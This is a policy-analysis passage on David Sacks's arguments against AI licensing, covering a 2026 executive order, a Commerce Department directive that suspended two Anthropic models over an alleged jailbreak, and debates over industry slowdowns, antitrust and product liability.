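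In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist who had been Vance's counsel, called the result "a minor win" for Sacks and the industry. He thought that the order was otherwise much like the earlier drafts, and that the fear of a voluntary system becoming mandatory remained.

### Two models withdrawn

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department under the export-control laws, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it couldn't comply without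 switching both models off for everyone, and complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown that night.

The next day, Sacks said he had talked to people inside and outside the government and believed Anthropic had refused to fix a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. He wrote that the directive was unrelated to the company's earlier clashes with the administration and that the problem would be easy to resolve. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026) also relayed a report by Semafor that Amazon had told the government about the jailbreak. Amazon sells AI models itself, but it had billions invested in Anthropic, so sabotaging the company would have cost it money. Lawrence (2026) reported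 in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce".

Had the administration built the gatekeeper that Sacks warned of? The two actions of June 2026 can be set beside the proposals of 2023:

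| | Altman's licence (proposed) | Biden's order | Trump's June order | The export-control directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models affected | Those above a set scale or capability | Those above 10²⁶ operations | Those above a classified threshold for cyber skills | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Compulsory? | Yes | Yes, but only reports | No | Yes |
| Government access before release? | Tests before release | No, only test results | Up to 30 days | No, Fable was already on sale |
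| Could officials keep a model off the market? | Yes | No | No | Yes, in effect |

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the June order as close to the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked. The June order is milder because participation is voluntary, but it goes further by letting officials examine the model itself before anyone outside the company uses it. Formally, neither order is a licensing system.

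The directive is the better candidate. It had the main power of a licence, to keep a product off the market, but lacked the features that make licensing tolerable, such as a published standard and a deadline for a decision. A company that has seen a rival's models disappear overnight will think hard before declining a "voluntary" review. OpenAI soon limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and by October an article in Lawfare was describing the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system.

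Sacks had been right in 2023 that officials with power over releases could use it selectively. One of the hosts had complained that November that contradictory rules let the government go after any company it disliked. The directive was issued under a law written for another purpose, and it applied to the company that Sacks and the administration had quarrelled with most. A serious jailbreak in a model this good at hacking would be a sensible reason to act, so this doesn't prove that the directive was a punishment. But outsiders couldn't check, which was the hosts' original complaint about giving officials this kind of power. Sacks took the government's side this time, though he would probably have been less relaxed if Biden's Commerce Department had sent the letter.

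The episode fits badly with the other half of his argument, that licensing protects incumbents, because this version of licensing began by hurting Anthropic, one of the largest. But Anthropic could survive on its older models for three weeks, and a start-up with only one product might not have.

### The call to slow down

In July Sacks returned to open models and made the version of his argument with the strongest economic basis. Some people wanted the government to treat Chinese open-weight models as tainted by stolen intellectual property. Sacks said on the podcast that this would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He pointed out that the coding company Cursor and Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's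 former technology chief Mira Murati, had both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. They could run it on their own computers without sending any data to China.

The examples show how such a restriction would harm small American firms, but not whether the accusations of theft are true or that Anthropic had made them to get rid of competitors. The argument is also slightly at odds with his older one, that American rules would let China win, because China is already doing rather well if American start-ups depend on its models.

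The quarrel became more direct in August, when Sacks compared the approval system he thought Amodei wanted to the DMV. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower development of the most advanced models. He later summed up its plan in three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would control the pace of AI together. The United States would then seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. OpenAI also supported a slowdown, and some lab leaders wanted the industry to have a regulator of its own.

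Sacks told both companies to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that they were the frontier, so if they didn't want anyone to build superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it themselves. But he rejected what they wanted in return. He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay when a defective product hurts someone. He also questioned the independence of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. In an interview at about the same time, he said safety was up to the developers and that "this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

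The jab about superintelligence has some force. A company that believes its next product could end the world should not need a promise about market share before it stops. The usual answer is that stopping alone would achieve little. Suppose two labs would both prefer to slow down together, but each thinks the worst outcome is to slow down while the other races ahead. Both will race, even though neither wants to. An agreement would solve the problem, but antitrust law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Sacks was telling them to agree while objecting to the legal change that might let them do so without antitrust risk.

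Sacks was still right to be suspicious of the waiver, because companies allowed to agree to delay a dangerous model might also agree to delay a cheap one. A law limiting how fast anyone could proceed would avoid this, since companies that obey the same law haven't formed a cartel, but it would need a regulator to enforce it, which Sacks didn't want.

He proposes product liability, which is reasonable for ordinary harms. Start-ups don't have to ask permission, and a company whose product turns out to be safe pays nothing in advance except insurance. Constantin notes that the European Union is moving the same way. From 9 December 2026, its rules will treat software sold on its own as a product, so victims won't have to prove the maker was careless.

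Liability works much worse for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so spending up to $1 billion to remove the risk would be worthwhile. But a developer worth only $50 billion can't lose more than that in court, so its own expected loss is just $50 million. If it considered only lawsuits, it would spend a twentieth of what it should. The gap would be wider for a smaller company.

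Sacks's proposal also depends on the states, because most American product liability law is state law. It is consistent with his earlier statement, in December 2025, that preemption would leave generally applicable state laws alone. But the result would still be a patchwork, with 50 sets of courts deciding what a defective AI model is.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic did part of what Sacks had suggested. Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay will last at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Amodei said no particular incident had caused it. The company did not ask anyone for permission or get an antitrust waiver.

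So Sacks was right that a lab can slow down by itself, but doing so may not make much difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the slowdown would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, so it had reason to find Anthropic's step too small. But the estimate is plausible, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, as does work at other labs, and six weeks is short. It supports Amodei's claim that voluntary restraint isn't enough.

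Amodei doesn't want a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the labs, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He presented the company's own steps as a demonstration of these principles. A sceptic could say that a short delay is an easy way to promote a law that would bind everyone else.

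The five elements would affect competition differently. Audits are a fixed cost, so the old argument about protecting incumbents applies to them unless the law exempts small firms. A speed limit that applies only to the leading companies would do roughly the opposite, because it gives the others time to catch up. If it also stops the others from catching up, it becomes the cartel Sacks described, enforced by the government.

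Sacks was by then further from official policy than his title suggests. He dismissed Amodei's plan, but the administration he advises apparently agreed with part of it. Amodei wrote that a White House document, the *Accord on Super Intelligence*, had advocated industry-wide steps similar to the plan's embedded evaluators.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Sacks has objected to requiring government permission for AI models in every version of the argument since April 2023. He has also consistently defended open-weight models and expected mild rules to grow into strict ones. His alternative has stayed roughly the same too. In 2023 he wanted to see how far the companies' own safety teams could get, and in September 2026 he still thought safety was the companies' job, though models had become good enough at hacking to alarm his own side.

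Sacks's main target changed from OpenAI in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just called for AI licensing, to Anthropic by October 2025. One explanation is that the companies had changed their positions. OpenAI was asking for relief from state laws while Anthropic was endorsing new ones, so a consistent opponent of AI rules would have switched targets too. Another explanation is politics. Anthropic had hired Biden officials, while Altman had stood beside Trump in January 2025 to announce a huge data-centre project. In September 2026, when OpenAI was also calling for a slowdown, Sacks criticized both companies together. This is modest evidence for the first explanation, although he still aimed his sharpest personal attacks at Amodei.

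Sacks's view of the danger has changed more than his view of the rules. As late as May 2025 he shared some of the worry about losing control of AI. By September 2026 he was calling other people's fear a panic. He may have had good reasons for changing his mind, but the regulatory capture argument can't be one of them, because it is about rules and not about whether AI is dangerous.
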